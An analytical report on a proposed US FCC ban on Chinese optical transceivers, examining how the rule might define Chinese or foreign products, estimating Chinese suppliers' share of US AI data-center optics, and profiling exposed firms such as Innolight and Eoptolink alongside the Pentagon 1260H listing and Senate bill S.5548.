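A rule based on ownership would affect Innolight most. When the FCC lists a company, the ban extends to its subsidiaries and affiliates, so Innolight couldn't avoid the ban by using the TeraHop brand. The FCC considers a company to have "produced" a device if it has substantial responsibility for, or control over, a major stage such as design, manufacture or assembly. A device that a listed company assembles therefore counts as its product whatever parts it contains, including American chips.

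By the same reasoning, a Cisco label wouldn't change the status of a module that Innolight made. One device can have several producers, and the FCC has held since 2022 that relabelling listed equipment doesn't take it off the list. Relabelling is hard to detect, though, because a company that relabels a certified product can get its own FCC ID without the agency receiving anything that links the new ID to the original product.

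The FCC's example involves Eken, a maker of doorbell cameras. In early 2024, researchers disclosed that hackers could view video from the cameras, and an FCC commissioner began investigating. Twelve days later, a company called Converge Beauty got new IDs for identical cameras without new tests. Eken employees had signed the filing. Cisco has far more to lose from a false declaration than Converge Beauty did, so obscure resellers are probably the larger risk.

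It is less clear whether the ban would cover a module that an American company builds from a licensed Chinese design, using firmware it wrote itself. Eagle Electronics, a US module maker in another field, asked the FCC not to treat such a product as foreign if an American company has exclusive control of the design and firmware and meets other security conditions. Its competitor Telit Cinterion wants a much broader definition that would include any company that designs, supplies or signs firmware for a device. The FCC has said only that it doesn't intend to treat the origin of a design as decisive by itself.

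Cignal AI thinks Reuters hinted at a company-based rule, but that is hard to reconcile with three of Reuters's sources, who described a general ban with exemptions. Under a general ban with exemptions, the FCC wouldn't need to define "Chinese".

It would need to define "foreign", and the FCC's approach is much stricter than a customs rule based on final assembly. In the router finding, production includes any major stage, including design and development. In July the FCC proposed treating a product as foreign unless it is manufactured in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of its component cost, a threshold that would rise to 75% in 2029. All three modules in the table would almost certainly be foreign under that test, as would a module that an American company assembled in Texas from mostly Asian parts.

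段's reassurance that Chinese companies could keep supplying the United States from Southeast Asia would then be wrong for new models. The analysis on 凤凰网 is right that modules from Thailand or Malaysia would have no automatic exemption. However, the FCC also asked in July whether to use a narrower test based on trade law, which could make the place of final processing more important.

Under the expected pattern, officials would consider whether a company is Chinese when it applied for an exemption. They would see its ownership, investors and supply chain, and could refuse Innolight while approving an American company that uses a factory in the same country. They could also exempt a whole class of suppliers at once, as they did with some drones. Either way, which suppliers count as Chinese in practice would depend more on decisions at the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security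 than on the published entry.

### Optics built into a switch

The wording matters even more for co-packaged optics, which arrive inside a switch. If the FCC lists "optical transceivers produced in a foreign country", the listing might not cover a switch that contains them. The July rule on components applies only to parts from companies that the list names, so a switch containing Chinese co-packaged optics might still get approval. Plug-in modules already installed in a switch or server could raise a similar question.

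Naming Innolight wouldn't necessarily solve this. If the entry covered only "optical transceivers produced by Innolight", another company's switch with Innolight parts would pass under the component rule, because the FCC wouldn't bar that switch even if Innolight had made all of it. The FCC would need a broader entry, like the one that covers all of Huawei's telecommunications equipment. Even then, the rule would apply only to parts with digital electronics, not to a simple lens or fiber connector.

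Another solution is to cover components, as the drone entry does. It includes complete drones and their "critical components," which the FCC interprets as parts designed mainly for use in drones. A similar entry for transceivers could include optical parts inside a switch, but it could also stop American manufacturers from importing some of the parts they need.

Many co-packaged designs also use a separate laser that plugs into the front of the switch and supplies the light. Cignal AI expects a ban to affect new versions of these lasers assembled in China. Customs officers could find them easily, but the lasers carry no data and don't convert signals, so an entry limited to transceivers might not cover them.

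## How much of the equipment in US AI data centers is Chinese?

There seems to be no public inventory of the equipment in US data centers, so outsiders have to infer its origin from sales. Chinese companies probably make about half of the transceivers that American operators buy, and more than half of the fast ones used in new AI clusters. Their share of the other equipment is harder to estimate.

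Recent sales are a fair guide to installed equipment because most fast transceivers are new. Manufacturers shipped over 42 million modules of 400G and faster worldwide in 2025, up more than 80% from 2024, according to Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Surpasses $19B in 2025* (2026). They shipped almost 20 million more in the first quarter of 2026, according to Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026). Including 2024 shipments, the total is about 85 million, nearly three-quarters of them shipped since January 2025.

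### Why the market shares differ

Counterpoint Research estimates that Innolight took about 27% of global revenue from data center transceivers in 2025, and that all Chinese makers took about 60% of revenue and nearly two-thirds of units. If both totals are right, the average Chinese module sold for 20 to 25% less than the average module from other makers. Chinese makers may charge less for the same module, but they also sell more of the slower ones. US export controls keep the best AI chips from Chinese cloud companies, whose clusters mostly need 100G and 400G links, according to Counterpoint.

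Cignal AI gives Innolight a higher share, 34%, based on $2.6 billion of a $7.7 billion market in the first quarter of 2026. It presented this as a correction to a lower share that Reuters had quoted, but most of the difference from Counterpoint's figure is probably because the two cover different periods. For all of 2025, Cignal AI estimates that Innolight had more than $5 billion of a market of more than $19 billion, or about 26%, which is almost the same as Counterpoint's estimate. Innolight's share then jumped while the market was doubling.

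Cignal AI also puts the combined share of all Chinese-headquartered suppliers at roughly 60%, with Innolight, Eoptolink and a smaller rival, HG Genuine, accounting for 51%. This total matches Counterpoint's, but Cignal AI's figure for Innolight is much higher. Either the other Chinese makers lost market share early in 2026, or the two firms are counting different things.

Counterpoint and Cignal AI seem to count different things. Counterpoint's figures are for finished modules, whereas Cignal AI measures sales of "optical components" and includes companies such as Mitsubishi, which supplies lasers to module makers. A laser that Mitsubishi sells to Innolight could therefore count once as a laser and again as part of Innolight's module. This would make the Chinese share of finished modules look smaller than it is.

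Innolight's share depends just as much on the estimate of market size. Its $5 billion would be 31% of the $16.2 billion that Frost & Sullivan counts for data-center optical links in 2025, but only 20% of the $24.8 billion that LightCounting counts for optical interconnects. The LightCounting figure covers telecom as well as data centers, according to Zhongji Innolight's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), which cites it.

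Seven of the world's ten largest transceiver suppliers are Chinese, and two of them, Innolight and Eoptolink, together hold over 60% of the market for modules of 800G and faster, according to LightCounting data reported by Caixin and cited by The Next Web. The Foundation for American Innovation wrote in May 2026 that eight of the top ten were Chinese, but it used 2024 sales figures, so its ranking may have been older. The difference matters little because a count of companies doesn't show how much each one sells.

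The headline of a Tom's Hardware article, *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (Martindale, 2026), gives China a "56% global market share". The number almost certainly comes from TrendForce's *China Accounts for 56% of Global Optical Module Manufacturing* (2026), published six days earlier, which estimates manufacturing capacity rather than sales. According to the full text on I-Connect007, TrendForce expected Chinese module makers to have about 56% of the world's contract manufacturing capacity in 2026. Innolight, Eoptolink and Cambridge Industries Group (CIG), the exporters that serve North America, have about 46%.

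Here are the estimates side by side:

| Source | Period | What it measures | Innolight | Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint Research | 2025 | Module revenue | About 27% | About 60% |
| Counterpoint Research | 2025 | Modules sold | – | Nearly two-thirds |
| Cignal AI | 2025 | Revenue from data center optical components | About 26% | – |
| Cignal AI | First quarter of 2026 | Revenue from data center optical components | 34% | About 60% |
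| LightCounting, via The Next Web | Not stated | Market for 800G and faster | – | Over 60% for Innolight and Eoptolink alone |
| TrendForce | 2026 (estimate) | Manufacturing capacity | – | About 56% |

All of these estimates classify modules by the company that makes them. A module from Innolight's factory in Thailand counts as Chinese, while one that Coherent, an American company, makes in China does not. Very few modules are made in the United States. Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom* quotes an executive at a large networking company as saying that nobody was building them there "at any volume". A ban on all new foreign-made models would therefore affect nearly every supplier until officials granted exemptions.

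### From world sales to American purchases

A share of world sales isn't a share of US sales, because Chinese makers also sell at home and American ones may do better with American customers. The best evidence on the US market comes from Innolight. Cignal AI estimates that over 60% of its business is with US hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. For the first quarter of 2026 that gives

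$2.6 billion × 60% ≈ $1.6 billion.

Innolight's accounts give a similar but higher figure. The company booked 61.7% of its first-quarter revenue in the United States, or roughly 12 billion yuan, according to Caixin figures in The Next Web. That is $1.8 billion at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar. The figure is higher mainly because Innolight reported total revenue of 19.5 billion yuan (about $2.9 billion), somewhat more than Cignal AI attributes to its data center products.

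The two percentages are close but measure different things. Cignal AI classifies sales by customer, so its figure may include modules that American hyperscalers install in Ireland or Singapore. The accounts classify sales by region, so their US figure may leave out modules that a factory in Asia buys, plugs into switches and ships to Texas. Zhongji Innolight reported that 94.8% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from outside mainland China, so about a third of its sales went to places other than mainland China and the United States. Some of those modules probably end up in US data centers. If all of them did, the $1.6 billion would rise to $2.5 billion.

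Dividing Cignal AI's $7.7 billion market figure by the 20 million fast modules shipped in the quarter gives about $385 each. At that price, $1.6 billion buys about four million modules, enough for a million GPUs at four per GPU. This estimate is very rough because the $7.7 billion also includes slower modules and loose parts, while Innolight sells a lot of the most expensive models.

Estimating the Chinese share of American purchases takes more guesswork. On Cignal AI's figures, Chinese companies sold about $4.6 billion of data center optics worldwide in the quarter, and everyone else sold about $3.1 billion. Suppose that Eoptolink, with sales of $1.1 billion, sells the same proportion to American buyers as Innolight does, and that the smaller Chinese makers sell them nothing. Chinese sales to American buyers would then be about $2.3 billion. The share depends on how much of the other $3.1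 billion also goes to American buyers:

| Assumption | Chinese sales to US buyers | Other makers' sales to US buyers | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other makers sell only to US buyers | $2.3 billion | $3.1 billion | 43% |
| Other makers sell 62% to US buyers, like Innolight | $2.3 billion | $1.9 billion | 55% |
| Same, but everything Innolight and Eoptolink sell outside China goes to US buyers | $3.5 billion | $1.9 billion | 65% |

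(The last row uses The Next Web's figure that Eoptolink earns 96% of its revenue from exports.)

The middle row seems the most plausible, since the other two depend on extreme assumptions. The estimates have errors in both directions. The $3.1 billion probably includes lasers that American and Japanese companies sell to Chinese module makers, which would make the real Chinese share higher. Cignal AI's list of the companies it covers omits NVIDIA, which ships many modules under its own name. Counting those would lower the Chinese share, unless a Chinese company made them.

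Cignal AI says hyperscalers buy most of their optics from Chinese manufacturers, which fits the middle row. The Foundation for American Innovation says Innolight and Eoptolink alone supply "the bulk" of the high-speed transceivers in American data centers, which may be true of recent AI clusters.

The dependence also seems to be growing. Zhongji Innolight's revenue from outside mainland China tripled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its mainland revenue rose by 8%. Its total sales for the half-year were 41.8 billion yuan, including 22.3 billion in the second quarter. If the US share of revenue held steady, Innolight's US sales rose to about $2 billion in that quarter.

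### The modules in AI clusters

AI clusters mostly use the fastest optical modules, and the two leading Chinese companies are strongest in that part of the market. According to LightCounting, the two hold over 60% of the world market for modules of 800G and above. Counterpoint Research estimates that the leading Chinese makers earn over 90% of their 800G and 1.6T revenue abroad, mainly from US hyperscalers.

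Together, these figures give a rough minimum for Innolight and Eoptolink's share of the market outside China. Of every $100 the world spends on fast modules, at least $60 goes to the two companies, including at least $54 from buyers outside China. Other makers receive at most $40. Even if all of that came from outside China, the two companies' share there would be at least 54 ÷ (54 + 40), or 57%. This estimate assumes that the two research firms' figures are compatible. It covers all countries outside China, not only the United States, but American companies are by far the biggest buyers.

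Innolight's lead may be even larger in 1.6T modules than in 800G. It held over 40% of the 800G market in 2025 and an estimated 50 to 70% of the 1.6T market, according to The Star's *From optical modules to chips* (2026), an article that appears to come from China's state news agency. But 2025 was the first year of real 1.6T production, with most shipments in the last quarter, and Innolight could lose a lot of its early share as rivals start production. Cignal AI expects shipments of more than 10 million 1.6T modules in 2026, so that year's market shares will be a much better measure of Innolight's lead.

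Cignal AI's *Optical Component Revenue Reaches Nearly $25B in 2025* (2026) ranked Innolight first in 800G shipments but reported that Eoptolink, Coherent and NVIDIA were closing the gap. That was before the latest jump in Innolight's sales. Eoptolink is also Chinese, so a smaller lead for Innolight doesn't necessarily mean a smaller Chinese share.

### What each company buys

There is good evidence about who the customers are, but much less about how much each one buys. The Star reports that NVIDIA, Google and Amazon use modules from both Innolight and Eoptolink in their AI clusters. The Wire China's *Company in the News* (2026) reports that Innolight's five largest customers provide 75% of its revenue. The Wire China lists Google, NVIDIA and the Chinese companies Huawei and Alibaba among Innolight's customers.

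If the 75% figure applied to the first quarter of 2026, the five largest customers would have bought an average of nearly $400 million of modules each. They can't all be American companies that take delivery in the US, because the US accounts for only 62% of revenue. The remaining sales to these five could be to a Chinese customer, or to American companies whose suppliers take delivery in Asia.

NVIDIA is unusual in both buying modules from Chinese makers and selling modules under its own name. According to Cignal AI, it relies heavily on Fabrinet, a contract manufacturer, which builds products that other companies design and sell. An operator that buys a complete NVIDIA cluster may therefore have fewer Chinese modules than one that designs its own network and buys modules directly. The size of the difference is unclear because the maker of a module can't be identified from an NVIDIA label.

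Innolight has said publicly that it is taking part in a Google project for a new 2.4-terabit module, according to Cignal AI. If Google also placed the disputed order for 12 million near-packaged units with Innolight and Eoptolink, it would depend on the two companies for much more than today's plug-in modules.

The evidence that Microsoft and Meta use Chinese modules is mostly indirect. Both lobbied against the ban, but even a company that bought nothing from China would have some reason to do so, since a ban would send its competitors to its own suppliers and push up prices. Tom's Hardware reports that Microsoft has 35 data centers under construction in the United States and plans 134 more, so it has an interest in cheap and plentiful modules. Cignal AI says that all hyperscalers use the kinds of modules a ban might cover, as do many smaller cloud companies, other businesses and phone companies.

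### How Chinese is a Chinese module?

Modules counted as Chinese in these estimates contain a lot of foreign technology. Optical and electrical chips usually make up more than half the material cost of a mainstream high-speed module, according to Zhongji Innolight, and the suppliers of the fastest electrical chips are mainly outside China. Innolight's production costs were 54% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. If materials account for most of those costs, roughly a quarter of what Google pays for an Innolight module goes to chip suppliers, many of them American or Japanese.

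Innolight keeps more than that, with a gross margin of 46% on transceivers, up from 39% a year earlier. This suggests that customers are paying for scarce manufacturing capacity as well as parts.

Modules from American companies also contain Chinese parts. Cignal AI says most high-end lasers come from outside China, but packaging, substrates (the base materials for chips and circuits) and passive parts generally come from China. Passive parts, such as lenses and filters, make up 10 to 20% of material costs. One networking executive told Fierce Network that "most lasers come through China", which seems to contradict Cignal AI. Perhaps the executive was including cheaper lasers, or foreign lasers packaged in Chinese factories.

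Chinese modules will probably contain more Chinese parts in the future. According to Caixin Global, Beijing wants domestic suppliers to provide 45% of high-end EML chips (lasers with built-in modulators) by 2028. Chinese companies are much further behind in DSPs, so Innolight would still depend on Broadcom and Marvell for them even if the laser program succeeded.

### The exception: links between data centers

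Chinese makers are much weaker in the modules that connect one data center to another, often over tens or hundreds of kilometers. These are usually coherent modules, which carry more data farther than ordinary modules but cost more. An ordinary module encodes data only in the brightness of the light. A coherent module also uses the light's phase (where the waves are in their cycle) and polarization (the direction in which they vibrate), which the receiver decodes by comparing the incoming light with its own laser. The technique shares its name with the company Coherent, but many companies use it.

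Marvell, Ciena and Cisco's Acacia dominate the market for 400G coherent modules, and Nokia joins them at 800G, according to Cignal AI. None of the four is Chinese, and all make their modules outside China. Meta has begun connecting its sites with long-distance 800G modules on a large scale, and Acacia has taken an early lead in supplying them, Cignal AI reports.

A ban on Chinese transceivers would therefore have little effect on links between sites, but those links are a small part of the market. Cignal AI counts coherent modules as telecom equipment. All telecom optical components brought in $2.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $7.7 billion for data center components, and much of the $2.0 billion presumably came from phone companies.

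The exception may not last. Innolight already sells 400G and 800G coherent modules and says it can mass-produce the main optical parts itself. It is also developing 1.6T and 3.2T "coherent-lite" modules, a simplified version for shorter distances. Google's 2.4-terabit project uses the same approach. If coherent technology moves inside the data center, Innolight could enter the field through its existing customers.

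### Other Chinese equipment

Transceivers are "one of the largest remaining Chinese positions" in AI hardware, Sameh Boujelbene of the research firm Dell'Oro told Fierce Network. This suggests dependence on Chinese suppliers is smaller for most other equipment, though she didn't give figures.

Switches are probably the clearest contrast with transceivers, because the FCC already blocks new Huawei and ZTE equipment. Huawei sold little in the United States even before that. Cignal AI estimates that all the Huawei equipment ever deployed in the country was worth only about $150 million, which is what Innolight sells to US hyperscalers in about nine days. Most of that Huawei equipment was presumably in phone networks.

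Servers are harder to classify. The most valuable chips in an AI server are usually American designs, but a server sold under an American brand can still contain Chinese circuit boards, cables or power supplies. Market shares by brand would not count these parts.

Power equipment is a separate concern for Washington. The FCC's July listing of foreign-made inverters covers some equipment that a data center might use to connect batteries or solar panels to the grid. Data centers may depend more on China for the batteries themselves, since many use lithium-ion cells for backup power and China makes most of the world's supply. But China's share of world production is an even weaker guide to its share of data centers' batteries than to its share of their transceivers, because data centers buy only a small fraction of the world's cells and may choose different suppliers from carmakers. The transceiver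 ban, as Reuters described it, would not cover any of this equipment.

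## Which Chinese companies would be hit?

A ban on new Chinese transceivers would mainly hit two companies, Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink. According to Cignal AI, they sold $3.7 billion of data center optics in the first quarter of 2026, about 80% of what all Chinese suppliers sold. Cignal AI expects a ban to directly hit a third company, HG Genuine, which probably sold about $200 million that quarter.

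### Zhongji Innolight

Liu Sheng founded InnoLight in 2008, and Zhongji, a company dating from 1987, bought it in 2017, according to Caproasia's *Zhongji Innolight*. Liu, who learned much of the business in the United States, has a doctorate from Georgia Tech and worked at Lucent Technologies and two smaller optics companies before starting his own. Zhongji took over InnoLight after it tried and failed to list on Nasdaq in 2015, The Wire China reports.

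Zhongji Innolight now sells more in six months than it did in all of 2025:

| Period | Revenue (billion yuan) | Growth on a year earlier | Share from outside mainland China | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 38.2 | – | About 90% | 57.3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 19.5 | 192% | Over 90% | 61.7% |
| First half of 2026 | 41.8 | 182% | 94.8% | – |

The US shares of sales come from Zhongji Innolight's draft Hong Kong prospectus, as reported in DealStreetAsia's *China's Zhongji Innolight moves closer to HK listing* (2026). Based on those shares, its 2025 US sales were about 21.9 billion yuan, or roughly $3 billion. The half-year growth rate comes from The Bamboo Works' *CIG redirects $225 million of IPO funds to massive optical business buildup*.

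Innolight's profit has grown even faster than its revenue, reaching 11.6 billion yuan in 2025 and 6.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Analysts had expected first-quarter revenue of 15.4 billion yuan, about a fifth less than the company achieved, according to CMB International's *Innolight (300308 CH)* (2026). The broker credits the rising profit margin partly to silicon photonics, a growing share of Innolight's sales.

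The best-known customers are Google, NVIDIA and Amazon. An article from the business daily 第一财经, carried by 凤凰网, says Innolight accounts for about 80% of NVIDIA's 800G purchases but gives no source. That figure is hard to reconcile with Cignal AI's view that NVIDIA relies heavily on Fabrinet, unless it excludes modules that Fabrinet assembles to NVIDIA's own designs.

Innolight has three module factories in mainland China, one in Thailand and one in Taiwan. The Thai plant started production in 2022. According to prospectus figures on 凤凰网, the company's mainland capacity was about twice its overseas capacity in 2024. In 2025 it could make 19.9 million modules a year overseas and 8.2 million on the mainland, and by the first quarter of 2026 its overseas capacity was about five times its mainland capacity. CMB International cites the expansion in Thailand as one reason for the company's strong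 first quarter.

Innolight may not have finished moving production overseas in 2025. It earned about 90% of its revenue abroad that year but had only 71% of its capacity there, so its mainland factories probably still made some modules for foreign buyers. The comparison is loose because the fast modules that foreigners buy cost more than the ones Innolight sells in China. At a ratio of five to one between overseas and mainland capacity, the overseas share is 83%, and the overseas factories were running at 87% of their capacity.

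Cignal AI writes that Innolight and other Chinese makers have been adding capacity in Thailand and Indonesia. None of the five plants is in Indonesia, so the Indonesian capacity may belong to other companies or to contract factories.

Innolight uses the name TeraHop for its business outside China. According to The Wire China, TeraHop is the group's overseas operating company and handles research and sales for foreign markets.

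Innolight raised a net HK$52.9 billion ($6.7 billion) by selling 54.5 million shares in Hong Kong, according to The Bamboo Works' *IPO fundraising leader Zhongji Innolight stumbles in trading debut*. Trading started on 30 July, five days before Reuters revealed the FCC's draft of the ban. The company had said it would spend 30% of the money on expanding its global capacity for high-speed transceivers and 35% on research, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Innolight Seeks USD8 Billion in Hong Kong’s Largest Listing*. The share for capacity comes to about $2 billion.

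The narrower version of the ban, covering only 3.2T modules, would not affect Innolight's current revenue, but it would hurt the company later. Cignal AI expects Innolight to be one of the leading makers of 3.2T modules when production starts in 2028, and the research money is presumably meant for products like these.

### Eoptolink

Eoptolink, based in Chengdu, is smaller and depends even more on exports. It earned 23.9 billion yuan abroad in 2025, or 96% of its total revenue of about 24.8 billion. The foreign share was 78% a year earlier, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

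The think tank also writes that the bulk of both companies' foreign revenue comes from North America. If "bulk" means at least half, Eoptolink's sales there were 12 billion yuan or more in 2025. The figures for Eoptolink don't list US sales separately, as Innolight's prospectus does.

Eoptolink's revenue was about two-thirds of Innolight's in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 it was less than half, at $1.1 billion against $2.6 billion, according to Cignal AI. Innolight's lead seems to have grown, although the two comparisons don't quite match because Cignal AI counts only data center products.

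Eoptolink makes the same kinds of modules as Innolight and shares its largest American customers. An unnamed telecom analyst told 第一财经 that Innolight, Eoptolink and the parts maker TFC began investing in Thailand, Malaysia and Vietnam around 2022, and that a considerable part of what they sell to American customers already comes from there. The analyst did not break this down by company, and Eoptolink's figures for overseas capacity seem harder to find than Innolight's.

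### The smaller companies

HG Genuine belongs to Huagong Tech, an industrial group listed in Shenzhen since 2000. Huagong has orders for its 800G and 1.6T modules through the end of 2026 and aims to ship 13 to 15 million AI modules this year, according to China Daily. It has been expanding production in Thailand, Vietnam, Hungary and South Korea.

This target is hard to reconcile with Cignal AI's figures. Cignal AI gives Innolight, Eoptolink and HG Genuine 51% of a $7.7 billion market, or about $3.9 billion, which leaves only about $200 million for HG Genuine, or less than $1 billion over a year. At the rough average price of $385 worked out earlier, 14 million modules would bring in $5.4 billion. Either HG Genuine expected to grow enormously during 2026, or most of its modules are cheap. If they are cheap 400G modules for Chinese cloud companies, a US ban would hurt it much less than the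 shipment target suggests. However, its order book for 800G and 1.6T modules is full, which is evidence against this.

Cignal AI lists Source Photonics as only "possibly" exposed, with a single-digit market share and factories in China. Dongshan Precision, a Chinese electronics manufacturer, agreed to buy the company in 2025. A rule based on manufacturing location would cover the modules Source Photonics makes in China, while a rule based on ownership would probably cover all of its modules.

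Accelink, a state-controlled optics maker in Wuhan, isn't on Cignal AI's list of exposed companies. That suggests it sells few data center modules to US customers, although a short list from one research firm is weak evidence.

A ban on modules would affect TFC only indirectly, because it supplies parts. If Innolight and Eoptolink lost orders, they would buy fewer parts, but TFC's sales might hardly change if American module makers took over those orders and bought parts from TFC.

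Cambridge Industries Group (CIG), one of the three exporters that TrendForce says serve North America, is investing as if it expects to keep its customers. It is putting about HK$5 billion into its transceiver business, including $225 million it had raised for other purposes, according to The Bamboo Works.

| Company | Data center optics sales, first quarter of 2026 | Share of revenue earned abroad | Factories outside mainland China | US measures aimed at it by name |
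|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innolight | $2.6 billion | About 90% (2025) | Thailand, Taiwan | 1260H list; Senate bill |
| Eoptolink | $1.1 billion | 96% (2025) | Southeast Asia | Recommended for 1260H list; Senate bill |
| HG Genuine | Roughly $200 million | Unclear | Parent company expanding in four countries | None reported |
| Source Photonics | Single-digit share of market | Unclear | Unclear | None reported |
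| TFC | Sells parts, not modules | Unclear | Southeast Asia | None reported |

### Why they depend on American buyers

US export controls help limit Chinese demand for 800G transceivers because they leave Chinese cloud companies with slower AI chips. A transceiver has to match the speed of the network card and switch it connects, so a Chinese company that can't buy chips that need 800G links has little reason to buy 800G modules, however many of them Chinese factories make.

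Mainland China has become a small market for Innolight. According to its accounts, the company earned only 5.2% of its revenue there in the first half of 2026, or about 2.2 billion yuan. If the US share of revenue stayed near 62%, its American sales were about 26 billion yuan. To replace them at home, Innolight would need new Chinese orders worth about twelve times its current sales there. Eoptolink sells even less in mainland China, under 1 billion yuan in all of 2025.

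Export controls only partly explain why Chinese module makers rely on American customers. American cloud companies are building far more than anyone else, and they would dominate orders at any large module maker even if China could buy chips freely. Chinese demand could also shift toward faster modules, because clusters built around Chinese AI chips will need faster links as those chips improve. Huawei and Alibaba are already Innolight customers.

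The ban would also not cover sales to American companies for use abroad, because the FCC controls only what enters the United States. Innolight, for instance, could keep selling new models to Google for its data centers in other countries, though it is unclear how much those sales would be worth.

### The Pentagon's list

In October 2025 Stephen Feinberg, the deputy secretary of war, wrote to the defense committees in Congress and recommended adding eight companies to the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies. Innolight and Eoptolink were among the eight, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

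Of Innolight and Eoptolink, only Innolight seems to have ended up on the Pentagon's list of military-linked companies. The Pentagon published an updated list of 188 entities on 8 June 2026, which also included Alibaba, Tencent and the carmaker BYD, according to Global Times' *WuXi AppTec sues US Defense Department over ‘wrongful’ military-linked designation* (2026). Innolight's prospectus confirms that the Pentagon added it that day. Reuters and a group of senators both discussed the two companies in late September but mentioned a listing only for Innolight. If the Pentagon had added Eoptolink too, they would almost certainly have said so. Nobody has publicly explained why Eoptolink was apparently left off.

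The list doesn't stop American companies from buying Innolight's modules or investors from buying its shares. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citi all helped run Innolight's share sale a few weeks after the company was added to the list.

Legally, the listing mainly affects the Pentagon's own purchases. A 2023 defense law bars the department from signing contracts with listed companies starting 30 June 2026, and from buying their products through other suppliers starting 30 June 2027. Innolight sells to cloud companies and equipment makers, not to the Pentagon, so the 2027 ban matters more to it. A cloud company with defense contracts might have to check which modules it uses for that work. Alibaba won a temporary reprieve in July from a separate restriction that penalizes lobbyists who represent listed companies, according to *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon*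 (2026).

The listing could matter more for the bans that may follow. The Foundation for American Innovation describes it as the usual first step toward banning the government, and sometimes the public, from buying a company's equipment. The Defense Department can supply the security finding that the FCC needs for a ban, and it's also one of the two departments that can grant exemptions. Exempting Innolight after calling it a military company would be inconsistent.

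Innolight rejected the designation on 10 June. It said that the Pentagon's grounds were factually wrong, and that it was neither a Chinese military company nor part of "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. It added that orders, production and supplies were all normal, according to 每日经济新闻's *中际旭创：公司被美国国防部列入1260H清单* (2026). In the draft prospectus, published in July, Innolight said it had seen no material cancellations, cuts or delays in orders since the designation. The first-half figures are consistent with this, but they include only three weeks after 8 June.

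The denial is harder to check, because the Pentagon's evidence against Innolight isn't public. A company can be listed for its ties to the Chinese state even if its products are commercial. A lawsuit by CXMT, China's largest maker of memory chips, may clarify how strong those ties must be. Mark Shi, a compliance lawyer in Shanghai, says the case will test whether broad links to China's industry ministry or its state-asset regulator are enough.

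Shi also thinks that recent rulings on the drone maker DJI, the sensor maker Hesai and the biotech company WuXi AppTec show that judges are willing to examine the government's evidence and grant interim relief. But interim relief is not the same as removal from the list. Innolight promised in June to take "appropriate measures" to protect its interests, but there is no sign that it has sued.

### The Senate bill

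On 25 September 2026 four senators introduced S.5548, a bill to keep Chinese transceivers out of the federal government's most sensitive systems. The sponsors were Republicans John Cornyn and Dave McCormick and Democrats John Fetterman and Ruben Gallego. The bill would restrict transceivers from Innolight and Eoptolink, and the secretaries of commerce and defense could add other companies, according to *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out of sensitive government* (2026), a Reuters report republished by AsiaOne.

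The bill would extend an existing federal procurement restriction on semiconductors to transceivers in "critical systems", according to the senators' press release, as summarized in the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *McCormick, Fetterman cosponsor bill to prevent Chinese-made optical transceivers from being used* (2026). Suppliers would have five years to find other sources, with waivers where the government needs them to protect supply or national security.

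The existing rule is very probably Section 5949 of a 2022 defense law. The section has two parts. Part A bars agencies from buying electronics that contain certain Chinese chips. Part B applies only to critical systems, but it extends to any electronic product or service that uses electronics containing the chips, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Implement Prohibition on Acquisition* (2026). Both parts should take effect on 23 December 2027, five years after the law passed.

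Critical systems here seem to mean intelligence, defense and cryptographic systems. 虎嗅网's *1700亿市值蒸发* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the bill, describes them this way and also says the bill explicitly exempts commercial cloud data centers. Neither Reuters nor the Sun-Gazette mentions such an exemption. The commentary is right about the practical effect, because a restriction on government purchases leaves Google free to choose the equipment for its own data centers.

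There could be an exception when a cloud company sells to the government. If the bill copies Part B, an intelligence agency couldn't buy a cloud service for a critical system when that service runs on Innolight modules. The provider would have to use other modules for that service, though presumably not in the rest of its data centers.

According to 虎嗅网, Citi told clients that national security purchases were a very small part of transceiver sales, and that investors generally believed neither Innolight nor Eoptolink was deeply involved in US defense or intelligence supply chains. Citi had just helped Innolight sell shares, so it wasn't neutral, but both companies' financial accounts support its view, because commercial orders explain nearly all of their growth.

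The commentary's larger concern is that officials could gradually widen the definition of a national security system to cover data centers that are now exempt. This is possible, but as Reuters describes the bill, the two secretaries could add companies to it, not new kinds of buildings or buyers. Adding those would presumably require another act of Congress or a new interpretation of the existing definition.

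The bill's five-year transition also limits its effect. Even if the bill passed in 2026, the transition would run until 2031. By then, if the market forecasts are right, most new spending will go to 3.2T and faster products that no company yet makes in volume. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### What the companies told investors in August

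The companies said little when news of the draft ban reached China on 5 August. A reporter from 中新经纬 phoned Innolight, Eoptolink and TFC that morning as an investor, according to 东方财富网's *新易盛、中际旭创、天孚通信，集体回应“美国光模块禁令”！* (2026). Innolight declined to comment on rumors while the FCC had issued nothing. Eoptolink said it would make a public announcement if the matter became serious enough to require one. TFC said the effect would depend on whether the story was true. A reporter from 第一财经 also tried Eoptolink, but the line was busy all day except for one call, which someone at the company cut off immediately.

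In their reported responses, none of the companies said whether models already on sale in the United States would stay on sale or whether modules from Thailand would count as Chinese, the two questions that matter most to shareholders. TechNode's *Chinese optical-module makers respond to reported US restrictions on imports* (2026) has the same three responses and nothing on either question. The companies may have had nothing useful to say because no text of the ban had been published.

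Investors therefore had to rely on brokers and the capacity figures in Innolight's prospectus. Analysts at the investment bank CICC, which had worked on Innolight's share sale, argued that policy could change where modules ship from but might not change who makes them best. Their argument holds only if suppliers could avoid the ban by shipping from elsewhere, which they couldn't do under a rule based on ownership.

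China's Commerce Ministry reacted more forcefully than the companies did. After the markets closed on 5 August, it barred people and organizations in China from dealing with Compliance Testing LLC, an American testing company, for supporting the FCC's recent measures against Chinese companies.

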